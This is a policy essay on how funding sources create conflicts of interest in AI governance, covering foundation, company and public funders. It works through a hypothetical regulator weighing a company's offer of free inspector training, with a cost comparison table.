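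Humanity AI takes no such risk with its founding members, because all ten are foundations. It has started slowly. The Siegel Family Endowment's *Who Controls AI?* announced 8 million dollars for 12 organisations and another 10 million for an open call, together less than 4% of the 500 million Humanity AI has pledged. The open call is a good sign, because it allows people the foundations do not already know to apply.

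Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and civil society together, treats its main company funding as general support, so a company cannot pay for a favourite programme, according to its *Transparency and Governance*. According to an older Partnership on AI page, its by-laws require equal numbers of directors from companies and nonprofits. This stops the companies from outvoting the other directors, but they could still block a proposal by voting together.

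Counting the board seats held by company employees can miss other financial ties. The Partnership on AI's *Our Team*, an undated list, includes directors from Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, as well as Vukosi Marivate, whose institute in Pretoria received $1 million from Google. He would be counted as an independent academic, and probably is one, but the board should know about the grant before it discusses Google.

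Public programmes avoid company donors. AI4D, which funds AI research and policy work in developing countries, gets its money from Canadian and British public bodies. The officials who choose what to fund answer to elected governments, but not to those of the countries where the research takes place. Public funding can also be cut. Britain plans to reduce aid to 0.3% of national income by 2027, so a laboratory that depends on AI4D also has reason to limit how much of its funding comes from one source and to plan for the end of a grant.

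AI4D's grantees can still work for companies, as the Global Center on AI Governance has for Google and Meta. A public funder could require grantees to publish all their income from companies. It should not ban that income unless it is willing to replace it.

### A regulator's decision

A hypothetical data protection authority needs to teach 20 inspectors how to examine AI systems. Its annual budget is 2 million dollars, including 30,000 for training. A large technology company offers a free five-day course taught by its own engineers. Four of the 20 inspectors are investigating a complaint against that company. The figures are invented, but Google has commissioned similar training for African regulators.

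The authority could refuse the offer and hire two university lecturers and an independent auditor. It could accept on condition that an outside expert reviews the syllabus, a critic of the company teaches one day, and the authority pays for the venue and meals. The four inspectors on the case would train separately. Or it could share a course with four neighbouring authorities, each paying a fifth of the design cost.

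| Cost to the authority | Refuse and buy a course | Accept with terms | Share a course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching and course design | $18,000 | $7,000 | $16,000 |
| Venue and meals | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Software for exercises | $3,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Legal work or administration | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Separate training for four inspectors | $0 | $5,000 | $0 |
| Total | $25,000 | $18,000 | $22,000 |

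With the safeguards, the free course saves the authority only $7,000, about a third of a percent of its annual budget. Dropping them would save more, but the company would then be teaching inspectors how to judge its own products.

However, the authority should check for conflicts of interest before it considers the saving. *WHO's Attempt to Navigate Commercial Influence and Conflicts of Interest* (Rodwin, 2020) criticises WHO guidance on nutrition programmes for letting governments accept a partner when the benefits exceed the risks, without a separate check for conflicts of interest. A large enough benefit could then justify almost any conflict. Here the company has an open case before the authority and a direct interest in what the inspectors learn. If the authority later cleared the company, the complainant could reasonably ask whether the free course had influenced the decision.

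The authority should therefore refuse the gift and buy its own course this year. It should also ask the lecturers about their company funding, since a university may be teaching a syllabus that the same company wrote. The shared course is cheaper, but five authorities might need a year to agree on it, and the inspectors already have a complaint to investigate. The authorities could start planning the shared course now for the next group.

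The authority could still invite the company's engineers to explain their systems at an open session in its own offices, invite rivals and critics on the same terms, and publish the slides. The inspectors would get the technical information without the company designing their training.

A poorer authority might not have 25,000 dollars. If a public donor paid the authority's 8,000 dollar share of the design work, the shared course would cost the authority 14,000 dollars. The authority could also charge every large company it regulates a compulsory fee and spend the income on training. The companies would still be paying, but none could choose the syllabus or threaten to withdraw the money.
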